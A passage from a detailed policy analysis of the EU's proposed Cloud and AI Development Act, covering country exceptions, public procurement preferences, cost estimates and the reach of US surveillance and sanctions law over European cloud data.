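Public contracts are harder to judge. US civilian agencies must normally use cloud services authorised by FedRAMP, the federal government's security approval programme. FedRAMP has no general ban on foreign-owned providers, but approval is slow and expensive, and the programme has confined data from the most sensitive unclassified systems to places under US jurisdiction. The Defense Department requires providers to keep its data in the United States or its territories unless an official authorises an exception. For classified work, a foreign-owned company needs a facility clearance, which it can get only by agreeing to limit its owner's influence. This may include handing control to American citizens with security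 clearances. SAP sells to American defence and intelligence agencies through a separate US subsidiary, SAP NS2.

These rules resemble level 3 on the location of data but are more flexible on ownership. A German owner can keep an American subsidiary that does classified work if the safeguards are strong enough. Without a listing, the Act would not give the American owner of a German company that option at level 3, so on paper the American rules allow more access than the Act would.

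In practice, European companies have worse access to the largest contracts. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded its main cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the only companies it had invited to bid. The Commission could reasonably cite that as evidence of unequal access. Article 18 does not specify what access must be equivalent to. The United States has a good case if the benchmark is the access the Act would give American providers, but a weaker one if it is the openness of European procurement today.

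William Fry says the CLOUD Act closes level 3 to American companies, but repealing that law would leave the sanctions and export controls in place. Orders made under an EU-US agreement on electronic evidence, which the two sides began negotiating in 2019, would meet the Data Act's rules, but the agreement would not limit sanctions, export controls or intelligence gathering. The firm considers a joint venture with a European partner the realistic route, citing S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales that works with Google. Such a venture needs no decision under Article 18 if the European partner actually controls it.

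### The United Kingdom, Japan and Switzerland

The Commission discussed its policy options with these three governments before it published the proposal. All three countries have better prospects than the United States, though none is certain to pass. In the table, only the adequacy row is based on decisions the Commission has already made. The other rows are interpretations of the draft.

| Condition | United States | United Kingdom | Japan | Switzerland |
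|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy decision | Partial: certified companies | Yes | Yes, for private companies | Yes |
| Access to data within the Data Act's rules | Probably fails | Doubtful | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| No forced disruption or unrecognised sanctions | Fails | Depends on the meaning of "legitimate" | Depends on the meaning of "legitimate" | Probably passes |
| No obstacles to supplying advanced technology | Probably fails | Passes if ordinary export controls do not count | Passes if ordinary export controls do not count | Passes if ordinary export controls do not count |
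| Open cloud market | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Equivalent access to public contracts | Arguable | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes |

The United Kingdom's weak point is its surveillance law. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers serve secret notices on communications companies, including some based abroad. Early in 2025, according to press reports, the government used one to demand access to encrypted data that Apple's customers store in its cloud, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British users. In Britain's favour, an independent judicial commissioner must approve such notices, and the Commission knew about these powers when it renewed the country's adequacy decision in December 2025. It would be awkward for the Commission to reject them for routine government files after accepting them for medical records. But because the notices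 are secret, outsiders can't easily verify how the government uses these powers, and a cautious member state could object on that ground.

Japan's 2019 adequacy decision covers private businesses, which should be enough for a cloud provider. Japan also has a mutual legal assistance agreement with the EU, so it can request evidence through a channel the Data Act accepts. It is less clear whether Japanese authorities have other powers that reach data held in Europe. A 2025 Japanese law allows the government to collect some communications data to detect cyberattacks, and the Commission would need to examine how far the law extends.

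Both countries also impose their own sanctions, and their lists do not always match the EU's. Whether this counts against them depends on what "legitimate" means. If it means that EU law does not forbid compliance, British and Japanese sanctions should not be a problem, because the EU regulation that forbids compliance is directed at American laws. If it means that the EU must have adopted the same measure, either country could fail by sanctioning someone the EU has not. The first meaning seems more sensible, but the wording allows the second.

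Switzerland has the best prospects of the four. Its law on embargoes allows the federal government to enforce sanctions imposed by the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or Switzerland's main trading partners. Switzerland has mostly followed the EU in practice, so a conflict is less likely. The Commission first found Swiss data protection adequate in 2000 and confirmed this in 2024.

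Switzerland and Japan can also cite their record of buying from foreign suppliers. The Swiss federal administration chose four American companies and the Chinese company Alibaba for its public cloud contracts in 2021. Japan's government cloud programme began with Amazon and Google. Buying from foreign companies on this scale suggests that neither country closes its public contracts to them, although it doesn't show that a European bidder would win.

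### What governments and companies outside the United States think

The proposal describes the Commission's talks with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in a single sentence. The Commission presented its options, gathered ideas on best practice and assessed the effects abroad. The sentence does not include the three governments' replies, so there is little evidence of whether they consider Article 18 a fair offer.

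Industry has been more open about its views. The Australian, Canadian and Japanese associations that signed the joint letter of June 2026 asked for openness to important trade partners, which Article 18 is supposed to provide. Australia has no adequacy decision, so its providers could not reach level 3 even if Australia met the other five conditions. Canada has an adequacy decision for commercial organisations. Japan would have a reasonable chance of being listed, but its association still signed, probably partly because companies planning investments now cannot rely on a decision the Commission might make later. The association may also object on principle to a system that sorts suppliers by country.

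Fewer than twenty countries and territories have an adequacy decision. India and Singapore, which both have large technology industries, are not among them. Many of the countries and territories with a decision, such as Andorra and the Faroe Islands, have no cloud industry that would compete for European government contracts.

### Whether the exception is a real opening

Supporters of Article 18 can argue that the conditions are public and identical for every country, and that a government can meet them by changing its laws. The EU already judges countries by their laws when it comes to personal data, and doing so here fits the Commission's view that the main danger is the reach of foreign law. The exception also counts against the charge of pure protectionism, because a government that only wanted to reserve contracts for its own companies would have little reason to let foreign ones qualify.

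A company, however, cannot satisfy Article 18 through investment or redesign. None of the six conditions concerns the security of the company's own service. A provider from a listed country could also lose its status because of a law that country's parliament passed or a trade dispute in which the provider had no part. Critics can add that the Commission, which wants European providers to gain market share, would decide which of their foreign rivals may compete.

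The conditions on open markets and public contracts are the critics' best evidence of discrimination, because neither makes European data safer. A country with ideal laws on surveillance and sanctions could still fail because it reserves government contracts for local companies. These two conditions make Article 18 partly a bargaining tool. Demanding reciprocity is normal in trade policy, and the EU may have good reasons to want it, but it is difficult to defend as a protection of public order.

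Switzerland and Japan seem to have a real chance of qualifying under the exception, provided that the Commission does not read the conditions literally. The United Kingdom might qualify after a dispute over surveillance. The United States would have to change laws that it regards as central to its security, and it is very unlikely to do so to help three companies sell more cloud services to European ministries. Listing the countries with the best prospects would change the European market very little, because they have few providers that could challenge the hyperscalers.

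Parliament and the Council could still make Article 18 more dependable by requiring the Commission to answer an application within a fixed time, giving customers a transition period when a country loses its status, and limiting the conditions to measures that affect users in the EU. Those changes would help a Swiss or Japanese provider, but not an American one.

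## How much of the market the buying rules would close

The assurance levels matter commercially only if public bodies have to apply them when buying cloud services. Articles 29 and 30 of the Commission's proposal would require this, but foreign-owned providers could still compete for most public contracts. The bigger uncertainty is private companies in critical sectors, which appear to spend far more on cloud services than governments do. Article 31 would let the Commission impose requirements on these companies later.

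### What a public body could buy

Within a year of the Act's entry into force, and at least every two years after that, each member state would have to assess the risks in its public sector's use of the cloud. EU institutions would assess their own use. A government would first identify the activities that contribute to preserving public order. These can be in security, defence, border management, justice or law enforcement, or in any sector covered by NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive that applies to sectors such as energy, health, banking, food and waste management. The government would then choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each activity, after considering how sensitive the data is and the harm if a foreign government obtained it unlawfully or the service stopped.

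Public bodies whose activities are not on this list would have to use services recognised at level 1, which a foreign-owned provider can reach through a self-assessment. Bodies whose activities are on the list could buy only services recognised at levels 2 to 4. A town library would presumably need level 1 for its catalogue. A defence ministry would need level 4 for its most critical systems, because the Commission has to specify how governments use the highest level for activities such as defence.

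Much of what lies between is unsettled, since the Act does not define public order. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a law firm commentary, gives transport and health as examples alongside law enforcement. A government could list a public hospital's patient records and leave out its canteen bookings, or list the whole hospital.

The wording of Article 30 leaves two gaps. It requires a service at "level 2, 3 or 4" but does not say that the level must be the one the government chose. Read literally, the article would let a court that needs level 3 buy a level 2 service, which an American subsidiary might be able to supply. Recital 64 refers to the "appropriate" level, and the Commission surely meant that, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out. Article 30 also covers only services that an authority buys for its "exclusive use", which probably means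 for itself and not for resale. If it meant equipment that no other customer shares, most ordinary cloud contracts would fall outside the rules.

The rules could also end existing contracts. If an assessment requires a body to change its service, the body must move within a reasonable period, which takes technical feasibility into account but cannot exceed 12 months. A hyperscaler that had paid for a level 2 audit could therefore lose a customer two years later because the government had raised the required level.

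A contracting authority, meaning a public body that buys under procurement law, could depart from the required level in exceptional cases if it gave good reasons. One of these conditions would have to apply:

- no recognised service can supply what it needs and there is no reasonable alternative, provided that the authority did not cause the problem by specifying the contract too narrowly;
- it ran a similar tender in the previous year and received no suitable bids or participants;
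- compliance would force it to buy at disproportionate cost.

These exceptions apply at every level, including level 4. The authority can use them without anyone's approval, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for disproportionate cost. Of the exceptions, the one for missing services would help hyperscalers most, because they sell many products that European firms do not. A ministry that wanted a hyperscaler's AI platform could argue that nothing comparable exists, although a European competitor could challenge that claim in court.

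Public bodies would probably rely heavily on the exceptions at first. The duty to buy recognised services and the procedure for recognising them both begin on the day the Act starts to apply, and recognition takes months for level 2 and above. The first risk assessments are due by the same day, but the Commission has to issue a methodology for them beforehand, and Article 29 sets no deadline for it.

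### Whether Europe would discriminate in 27 different ways

Daniel Friedlaender, who heads CCIA Europe, called the Act "a direct recipe for fragmented discrimination across Europe in 27 different ways". The association argues that the Commission would instruct governments to discriminate and then avoid responsibility for the results.

Providers would have to meet the same conditions in every member state, and a single recognition would be valid throughout the EU. Governments could differ only in which level they require for each activity. For example, if Denmark required level 2 for hospital records and France required level 3, an American subsidiary could bid in Denmark but not in France.

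Article 29 would limit these differences. The Commission would set a common methodology and templates, after a vote in a committee of national officials. Each government would report its results within three months and note any departures from the methodology. If the Commission found a level inappropriate, it could set the level itself. The wording seems to allow it to lower an excessive level as well as raise a weak one. This power would protect foreign providers, though CCIA Europe's statement doesn't mention it. The power would also make the Commission answerable for the outcome, at least where it declines to act.

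The protection may be weak in practice. The Commission is allowed but not required to correct a government, and it wants European providers to gain market share. It plans to run the whole Act with 25 staff, ten of them new, who would have to review assessments from 27 countries every two years. The EU treaties also leave national security to the member states, so a government could dispute a correction that concerned its army or intelligence service.

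The buying rules should also be compared with the present situation, which is already fragmented. According to Recital 47, some member states have their own definitions of a sovereign cloud and others are developing them. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) reports that public bodies favoured a coordinated approach because it would clarify how to protect their most critical uses.

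In their November 2026 report, Irion and Warso say they think the Act concentrates too much power in the Commission and exposes it to geopolitical pressure. They would have an independent board of national authorities keep national practice consistent. Their concern is plausible, because a foreign government that wanted lower levels would need to persuade one institution, and the Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements.

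Friedlaender's phrase is therefore a fair warning about how demand might vary, especially in the first few years, but it inaccurately describes the conditions for entering the market.

### Preferences in awarding contracts

A provider that reaches the required level still has to win the tender. Under Article 32, authorities buying "innovative" cloud services or AI systems would have to award some points for "Union added value". They would evaluate how far a bidder strengthens the EU's digital supply chain, uses technology developed in the EU, supports security of supply through its innovation, and delivers the service on hardware designed or made in the EU. Where European hardware is not available, non-European hardware could count if it contributes to security of supply.

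None of these criteria is based on ownership, so an American company that develops software in Munich could score better than a German company that resells American software on American processors. In general, European providers would probably still do better. The preference would apply in the large part of the market where the assurance levels exclude no one, so it is more relevant to the hyperscalers' everyday business than level 4 is.

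It is unclear how many contracts the article covers, because the Act does not define "innovative" and recital 67, which explains the article, omits the word. A contract for plain data storage might not be covered.

The weight of the preference is just as uncertain. Under Recital 67, authorities "could consider" a maximum of 15 points out of 120. The article itself contains no number, so an authority could award more points and argue that the recital's maximum is only a suggestion.

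Suppose an authority follows the recital and gives 105 points for price and quality and 15 for Union added value. A European provider gets all 15 of the added-value points and a hyperscaler gets 3. To win, the hyperscaler has to score more than 12 points higher than the European provider on price and quality.

| Bidder | Price and quality (out of 105) | Union added value (out of 15) | Total (out of 120) |
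|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| B, if it leads by 10 | 90 | 3 | 93 |
| B, if it leads by 14 | 94 | 3 | 97 |

With a 12-point advantage, Bidder A could charge up to about €14.3 million and still beat a €10 million bid of equal quality from Bidder B. This assumes that price accounts for 40 of the 105 points and that the authority uses a common formula, which gives the cheapest bid all the price points and the others a proportion of them. If price is worth 60 points, the limit falls to €12.5 million. Real gaps would often be smaller than 12 points, because a European provider is unlikely to get full marks while it depends on foreign chips. With a gap of 6 points and a price weight of 40, Bidder A could still charge nearly 18% more than Bidder B.

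Article 32 also requires these criteria to be "ancillary and not decisive in the award of the contract". Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet in a close contest. In the table, Bidder B wins by 10 points without Union added value and loses by 2 with it, so the preference decided the award. If an authority had to ignore the points whenever they changed the winner, the points would never affect who wins.

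The more sensible interpretation is that the criteria must carry a small weight and must not be a condition for bidding. Recital 67 supports this, as it describes them as subordinate to the core criteria. But a losing hyperscaler could quote the words "not decisive" from the article and show a court that it would have won without these criteria. Putting the 15-point ceiling into the article and deleting those words would make the rule clearer for both sides.

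The criteria must also be linked to the subject matter of the contract. In current EU procurement law, that phrase rules out points for a company's general policies. A bidder could get credit for the European software in the service it is offering, but probably not for a research centre it runs in another country. This too may change, because the Commission is revising procurement law as a whole. It had presented a Public Procurement Act by 10 September 2026, when CCIA Europe published its reaction (Peters, 2026, *Public Procurement Act*).

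Article 33 has attracted less attention but could redirect more money. It sets governments the objective of awarding at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized firms, a group that excludes every hyperscaler. Recital 68 applies the same percentage only to procedures for buying innovation, which are a much smaller category. Governments face no penalty for missing the objective, so its effect depends on how seriously they take it.

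### The preference for open source

Article 41 is headed "open source first", but it would only require the EU and its member states to encourage public bodies to use open standards and open-source components, taking into account functions, security, total cost and other objective criteria. A ministry could still buy a closed-source product.

The text may once have been stricter, since recital 84 refers to "obligations to conduct an open-source assessment" but no article contains such an obligation. Irion and Warso want to turn the encouragement of open source into a rule that it comes first.

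The objection to Article 41 is weak as a complaint about discrimination against foreigners. Encouraging open source disadvantages both Microsoft and the German company SAP because they sell proprietary software. Red Hat, which belongs to the American company IBM, has built its business on open source and could gain. So could the hyperscalers, which sell many open-source programs as ready-made services. Even the stricter rule that Irion and Warso propose would mainly change how providers make money from software, regardless of their nationality.

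### The extension to private companies

Article 31 covers private entities in the sectors that NIS2's first annex classes as highly critical, including energy, transport, banking, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. These entities "may" carry out assessments similar to those of governments, but this part of the article does not require them to. The Commission may also publish guidance.

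The article also lets the Commission go further and require such companies, by delegated act, to carry out an assessment. It must first consult the member states and conclude that "specific circumstances" make an assessment necessary. It can also specify the measures the companies must take to reduce the risk. The Act does not limit these measures, which could be as mild as a plan for changing supplier or as severe as a duty to use level 3 services.

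Parliament or the Council could block the delegated act within two months, or five if either asked for more time. CCIA Europe wants full legislative scrutiny before any extension beyond the public sector. This is one of its better arguments, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislators, and whether thousands of banks and energy companies must replace their main technology supplier seems essential. Listing the permitted measures in Article 31, without including a ban on foreign-controlled providers, would answer most of the objection.

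The Commission would reply that it needs to act fast if a foreign government threatens to cut off a power grid's computing. That need may justify temporary emergency powers, but Article 31 has no time limit.

The trade associations' claim about this extension has a basis in the impact assessment, whose executive summary says the staff's preferred option includes measures for the public sector and for essential private companies in the same NIS2 sectors. Some in Europe share the concern. Connect Europe (2026), which represents European telecommunications operators and welcomes the Act, lists possible indirect implications for private companies among the six topics on which it wants improvements.

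Private demand could also shift without any legal obligation. In recital 66, the Commission predicts that requirements for public authorities will "tend to be mirrored by private-sector entities operating in regulated industries", and that this spillover will realign the wider market over time. The Commission and its critics therefore expect the same shift but disagree about whether it is welcome. A bank that chooses a European cloud because it fears American sanctions is making an ordinary business decision, but its choice is less free if its supervisor starts to treat the levels set for government purchases as good practice.

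Foreign cloud providers could also lose business through software suppliers. For example, an Estonian company might run its case-management program on AWS and sell it to courts. If the courts required level 3, AWS would probably count as a subcontractor under foreign control, and the company would have to move the courts' version off AWS. Maintaining separate versions for public and private customers is expensive, so it might move the private version too. AWS could then lose more than the value of the court contracts, and a European firm would pay for the move.

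Switching cloud providers would be a large undertaking for the companies concerned. According to the European Commission's impact assessment, 53% of EU enterprises bought cloud services in 2025, up from 18% in 2014. Among large firms, the figure is above 80%, so most large companies in critical sectors have systems to migrate.

### How much demand is at stake

Critics on opposite sides of the debate have published two figures that allow a rough estimate of how much of the market the rules would close. Irion and Warso put about 70% of public sector activities at level 1, which leaves about 30% for levels 2 to 4. *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (Peters, 2026), a press release for CCIA Europe, summarises a study by the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank. The press release reports that essential entities spend about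 15 times as much on cloud services as is spent through public procurement.

If essential entities spend 15 times as much as the public sector, the public sector accounts for about 6% of their combined spending. The table combines this ratio with different assumptions about which spending would need level 2 or higher.

| Spending that needs level 2 or higher | Share of public and essential spending combined |
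|---|---|
| 30% of public spending | About 2% |
| All public spending | About 6% |
| 30% of public spending and 5% of essential entities' spending | About 7% |
| 30% of public spending and 25% of essential entities' spending | About 25% |

These percentages overstate the share of the whole market that the rules would close, because the market also includes shops, factories and other firms outside the critical sectors. They also overstate foreign providers' losses, because those providers may still qualify at level 2 and some of the spending already goes to European firms.

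However, these estimates could be too low. They use shares of activities rather than spending, and defence, health and tax systems probably use more computing than the average public activity. The ratio of 15 may also be too high, and it comes from a study that a party to the dispute paid for. With a ratio of 5, the top row of the table rises to 5%. Even so, public purchasing alone would close only a small part of the market, and any large effect would have to come through private companies.

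Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports that the Commission's impact assessment sets a target of raising those providers' share from around 15% to 30% by 2035. On ECIPE's ratio, European providers would gain at most 6 percentage points even if they won every public contract, so the Commission must expect most of the increase to come from elsewhere. Research funding and new data centres may contribute, but the share seems unlikely to double unless many private customers also change supplier.

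Doubling European providers' market share would still leave non-European providers with 70% of a larger market. If the market grew by 10% a year from 2026 to 2035, their European revenue would nearly double. That is much better for them than the "progressive market shutdown" CCIA Europe predicted in June, though a discriminatory rule would still be unfair.

Six organisations, including the consultancies Technopolis and Wavestone, carried out the research behind the impact assessment. The European Commission's *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026) appeared on 11 August, more than two months after the proposal, so the first round of reactions came before it. One of the six, OpenForum Europe, promotes open-source software and is not neutral on Article 41.

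### What the rules would cost

The Commission's upper estimate of the cost is €18 billion, and ECIPE's is €115 billion over ten years. CCIA Europe commissioned the ECIPE study. Its members include Amazon, Google, Meta and the British company Nscale, according to Fierce Network's *Sovereignty plays starring role in EU plan to triple data center capacity*. This is a reason to look closely at the study's assumptions, although it doesn't make the study wrong.

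Nearly all of the €115 billion consists of ECIPE's estimates for the direct exposure of public budgets (€33.3 billion) and the spillover to private companies (€80 billion). The headline claim that the Act would cost six times what the Commission estimated comes from comparing both estimates together with an official figure that leaves out private spillover. On public budgets alone, ECIPE's figure is less than twice the Commission's upper estimate, which is a normal difference between forecasts.

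The €80 billion cost estimate is based on applying the requirements to 25% of essential entities' workloads. The Act imposes nothing on these companies until the Commission adopts a delegated act, which might never happen or might require only milder measures, so it is hard to call this scenario conservative, as Peters does. If the cost is proportional to the workloads affected, a 5% share would reduce it to €16 billion. The text of Article 31 does not support the claim by Mitchell Rutledge of CCIA Europe that the private costs are "not hypothetical but inevitable".

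ECIPE is more convincing on the type of cost. It attributes 69% of the total impact to redesigning software and rewriting code. A program that uses a hyperscaler's own database and AI tools has to be changed before it can run on another cloud, so the price of new servers is a poor estimate of the cost of moving. The Commission's estimate is probably too low if it underrates this work.

The average burden in the study is €548 per worker over the decade, or about €55 a year. It is €1,711 in Luxembourg and around €900 in Denmark and Austria, because small, open and highly digital economies rely more on global software. These differences may influence how governments vote, even if the study overestimates the totals.

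Some of the money users spend would go to European programmers and cloud companies, so not all of it would be a loss to Europe. The Commission's staff expect the benefits to exceed the costs, most of which they describe as one-off. They expect savings from a single audit, joint purchasing, shared public computing capacity and open source, but their executive summary gives no amounts. The most important benefit, avoiding a foreign shutdown or data seizure, depends on how likely such an event is.

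### Proposals to narrow the rules or widen them

Irion and Warso expect the status quo to continue, partly because the public order test exempts most activities from the closer assessment that Article 29 requires for the rest. They also warn that the framework could cap what public bodies may demand. A city council that wanted level 3 for its schools' email could buy a level 3 service, since it would also satisfy level 1, but it is less clear that the council could reject a cheaper American bid for meeting only level 1. If it could not, the Act would protect a hyperscaler's access to the contract.

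Their analysis is more persuasive than the claim of a market shutdown, at least for public purchasing under the current text. But it depends on governments interpreting public order narrowly, and the sectors in Article 29 are broad enough for a determined government to put much more than 30% of its activities at the upper levels. The authors would prefer this. They recommend removing the public order test or defining it broadly, letting authorities require higher levels for other activities, and making the use of several cloud providers the default.

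In October 2026, CCIA Europe asked for the restrictions to be limited to sensitive workloads where a government has demonstrated a specific risk to public order. This is a smaller change than it sounds because Article 29 already has a public-order test, but governments would need evidence about each use and could not rely on a sector's general importance. That would make the 27 national assessments more consistent and easier to challenge. It would also make them slow, and a government may have good reason to prepare for a risk before it can prove that the risk exists.

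The association also repeated its June request to replace the rules on corporate origin with technical criteria, and asked for the same change to the rules on staff nationality. This request matters more to the hyperscalers than any change to the risk assessments.

Its remaining request is that the country test in Article 18 not apply to trusted partners that have bilateral procurement commitments with the EU. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom have such commitments in their trade agreements. The exemption would spare their providers a long wait for a Commission decision, but it would also admit a partner country even if its surveillance or sanctions laws failed the conditions of Article 18.

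## How large the risk from foreign control is

Whether it is fair to treat an American-owned cloud service differently from an otherwise identical European one depends partly on how much risk the owner adds. The Commission mainly fears that a foreign government could obtain European data or force a provider to stop a service. The US government has legal powers to do both. Judging by company figures, American criminal investigators very rarely take data from European organisations, but no comparable figures exist for intelligence agencies. No foreign government is known to have shut down a European public body's cloud, so estimates of how likely this is depend mostly on political judgement.

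### Which risks come from foreign control

Recital 50 of the Commission's proposal mentions sabotage, leaks of technology, political coercion and monopoly pricing, as well as data access and disruption.

Some of the examples in the European Commission's impact assessment have little to do with foreign control. The assessment cites the American company Broadcom, which bought VMware, whose software many clouds use to run virtual machines. Users then reported price increases of 800% to 1,500%. A European owner with the same market power could have raised prices too. The assessment also cites outages at AWS and an incident at the American security firm CrowdStrike, but such failures can happen wherever many customers rely on a few suppliers. Foreign control adds a separate risk only when a government outside the EU can make a provider act against its European customers.

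### How a CLOUD Act order works

The CLOUD Act grew out of a drugs investigation in which American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant in 2013 for a customer's emails stored in Ireland. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that the warrant did not reach data abroad. Congress passed the Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case. Under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, a provider must hand over customer data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States.

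To get the content of an account, an investigator normally applies to a judge for a warrant. The investigator must specify the data and show under oath probable cause to believe that a crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. If the judge agrees, the investigator serves the warrant on the provider, which retrieves and delivers the data. A court can forbid the provider to tell the customer.

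The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lets investigators obtain a subscriber's name, address, connection times and payment details with only a subpoena, which no judge has to approve in advance. It also lets them demand some stored content without a warrant if they notify the customer, although Microsoft says it insists on a warrant for content.

Two internal Justice Department policies make orders against foreign organisations less likely. According to AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, the department has advised prosecutors since 2017 to ask an organisation for its data before going to its cloud provider, unless there are special circumstances. Since 2023, prosecutors have also needed approval from the department's international office before compelling a provider to produce evidence they know is abroad. A future administration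 could withdraw either policy without changing the law.

#### Who can receive an order

The law applies to any provider of communication or remote computing services that falls under US jurisdiction, wherever it is headquartered. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains that even a company with no American office may be covered if it has directed enough of its business at American customers. OVHcloud has American data centres, so it cannot assume that it is exempt.

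Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire explain in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) that the law's reach depends on whether a company controls the data, regardless of where the data is stored. The law does not define control, and American courts have interpreted the same phrase, "possession, custody, or control", differently in civil cases. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it can do so in practice.

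The difference could decide whether a hyperscaler's technical safeguards protect it legally. Suppose an American parent has cut off its own access to its Irish subsidiary's servers. It cannot retrieve the data in practice, but it may still have the right to order the subsidiary to do so. A court that looked at practical ability might excuse the parent from handing over the data, while one that looked at legal rights might not.

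*Rechtsgutachten zur US-Rechtslage*, a legal opinion by University of Cologne scholars for the German interior ministry, concludes that a foreign subsidiary of an American company generally has to hand over data if the parent can control the server. The opinion became public through a freedom of information request, according to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*. IBM disagrees and told Verdict that the US government has no jurisdiction over its European entities. IBM may be right that a court cannot serve an order on those entities directly, but the court could still order the American parent to use its control over them.

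#### How a provider can resist

A provider can object that an order is invalid or too broad. The 2018 CLOUD Act also created a motion for cases in which obeying would break another country's law. The provider has 14 days to file it, and the customer must be neither an American nor a US resident. The motion is available only if the other country has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have one, and the EU is still negotiating.

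A provider that received an order for a German ministry's files could therefore not use this motion. It could still ask the court to weigh Germany's interests under comity, an older doctrine that Congress left in place, but the judge could decide that the American investigation mattered more. AWS describes the right to challenge orders that conflict with foreign law as a safeguard of the CLOUD Act, which overstates the protection while the EU has no agreement. AWS also notes in another post that foreign governments may be able to claim sovereign immunity. That could be a strong defence for a ministry, though probably not for a private hospital or an energy company.

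### Intelligence surveillance and sanctions

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows American agencies to collect the communications of non-Americans abroad, even if they do not suspect a crime. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can direct a provider to supply these communications. The court that oversees the programme approves its general rules once a year, according to datenrecht.ch's summary of the Cologne opinion.

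Section 702 is more worrying for a European ministry than the CLOUD Act. A ministry is an unlikely target of an American drugs investigation, but its foreign policy is a normal subject for an intelligence service. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* notes that a presidential directive forbids using Section 702 to give American businesses a commercial advantage, which should reassure companies more than governments. The law prohibits providers from ever disclosing that they received a Section 702 order, so a customer would have no way of knowing.

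Sanctions create the risk of disruption. Under a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the US president can declare an emergency and forbid American companies to deal with named people, organisations or countries. No judge has to approve this in advance. Except under the sanctions on Cuba and Iran, the bans do not usually bind a company's foreign subsidiaries. But the American parent could not help its subsidiary serve a sanctioned customer, and the subsidiary would find it difficult to do so alone if the parent runs the software.

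European ownership gives only partial protection. The US government can also sanction foreigners who support someone on its sanctions list, and a European provider with American customers or banks might drop a sanctioned client to protect itself. Only a provider with little business in the United States could safely ignore that threat.

### How often American authorities obtain European data

Microsoft publishes the most useful figures. They cover what it calls enterprise customers, which include public bodies as well as companies.

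| Period | Requests worldwide for enterprise customers' data | Non-US enterprise customers whose content, stored abroad, went to US law enforcement | Of these, customers in the EU or EFTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 173 | 5 | 0 |
| January to June 2025 | 168 | 5 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 190 | 3 | 1 |

Microsoft says the European customer in the first half of 2025 was a US government contractor. In the second half, Microsoft gave no government any content that a commercial, public-sector or educational customer kept on Azure.

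Amazon Web Services says that from 2020, when it began publishing this statistic, until June 2025 it gave the US government no content that companies or governments had stored outside the United States. *Number of CLOUD Act requests* (Jongen, Ramos and van Wengen, 2022) counted 12 disclosures by Microsoft between 2018 and June 2022. It also found one request to IBM for a European client's content, which IBM refused. The three lawyers, who were advising the Dutch government, called the risk low or very low.

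Microsoft's *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* defends the law with a weaker statistic, that disclosures of foreign enterprise content make up 0.008% of the demands Microsoft receives. Nearly all those demands concern personal accounts such as Outlook.com, so the percentage would be tiny even if investigators often took foreign companies' data. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft disclosed enterprise content to US law enforcement 31 times, affecting three foreign customers with data abroad. That proportion is much larger, though three customers worldwide is still a small number.

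The figures may also leave out some small public bodies. Microsoft generally counts a customer as an enterprise if it has more than 50 user licences or an Azure subscription, so a town hall with 30 staff might be counted as a consumer. In the second half of 2025, American authorities used warrants 115 times to seek consumer content stored outside the United States.

The more serious omission is foreign-intelligence orders, which Microsoft may report only in wide ranges and without the customers' countries. In the first half of 2025 it received fewer than 500 such orders for content, affecting between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. The number of people affected is probably lower, because one person can have several accounts. The figures don't show whether any of the accounts belonged to European officials. The evidence therefore supports the hyperscalers' claim that criminal investigators rarely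 take European organisations' data, but not the broader claim that the US government rarely does.

### Incidents on both sides

#### The International Criminal Court

The Commission's main example of disruption concerns Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The United States imposed sanctions on him in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. The impact assessment describes this as a suspension of service.

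Microsoft denies that it ever stopped or suspended its services to the court. It says it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the sanctioned official, Khan, which leaves open who disconnected his account. Either way, he lost access to it. The case shows that American sanctions can lead to an individual official losing an email account, but not that the US government has cut off a whole institution's services, and that distinction matters for other public bodies. The court nevertheless decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

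#### Microsoft France in the Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, under oath. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the question concerned data from UGAP, a central purchasing body for schools and local governments. The inquiry asked Carniaux to guarantee that the data would never go to American authorities without French consent. Carniaux replied "No, I cannot guarantee" it, in All About Industries' translation, but added that such a transfer had never happened.

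This answer describes the law rather than an actual incident, though critics treat it as an admission. An honest lawyer for any company under US jurisdiction, including a European company with enough American business, would have to say the same. The answer does show that keeping data in France is not enough to protect it.

#### OVHcloud in Canada

Opponents of ownership rules often cite a case in which Canadian police obtained an order in April 2024 for account data from OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary. According to the law firm CMS, the company argued that the data was outside Canada and that the subsidiary could not access it, but a court upheld the demand.

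CMS is clearly right to conclude that European ownership does not remove exposure to foreign law. The case also raises doubts about the Act's criteria, because an argument similar to the one that failed to satisfy the Canadian court is accepted even at level 4 when the provider is European. Still, the order concerned particular accounts in a criminal investigation, and Canada had no obvious way to stop OVHcloud's services in France.

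#### Takeovers and shutdowns

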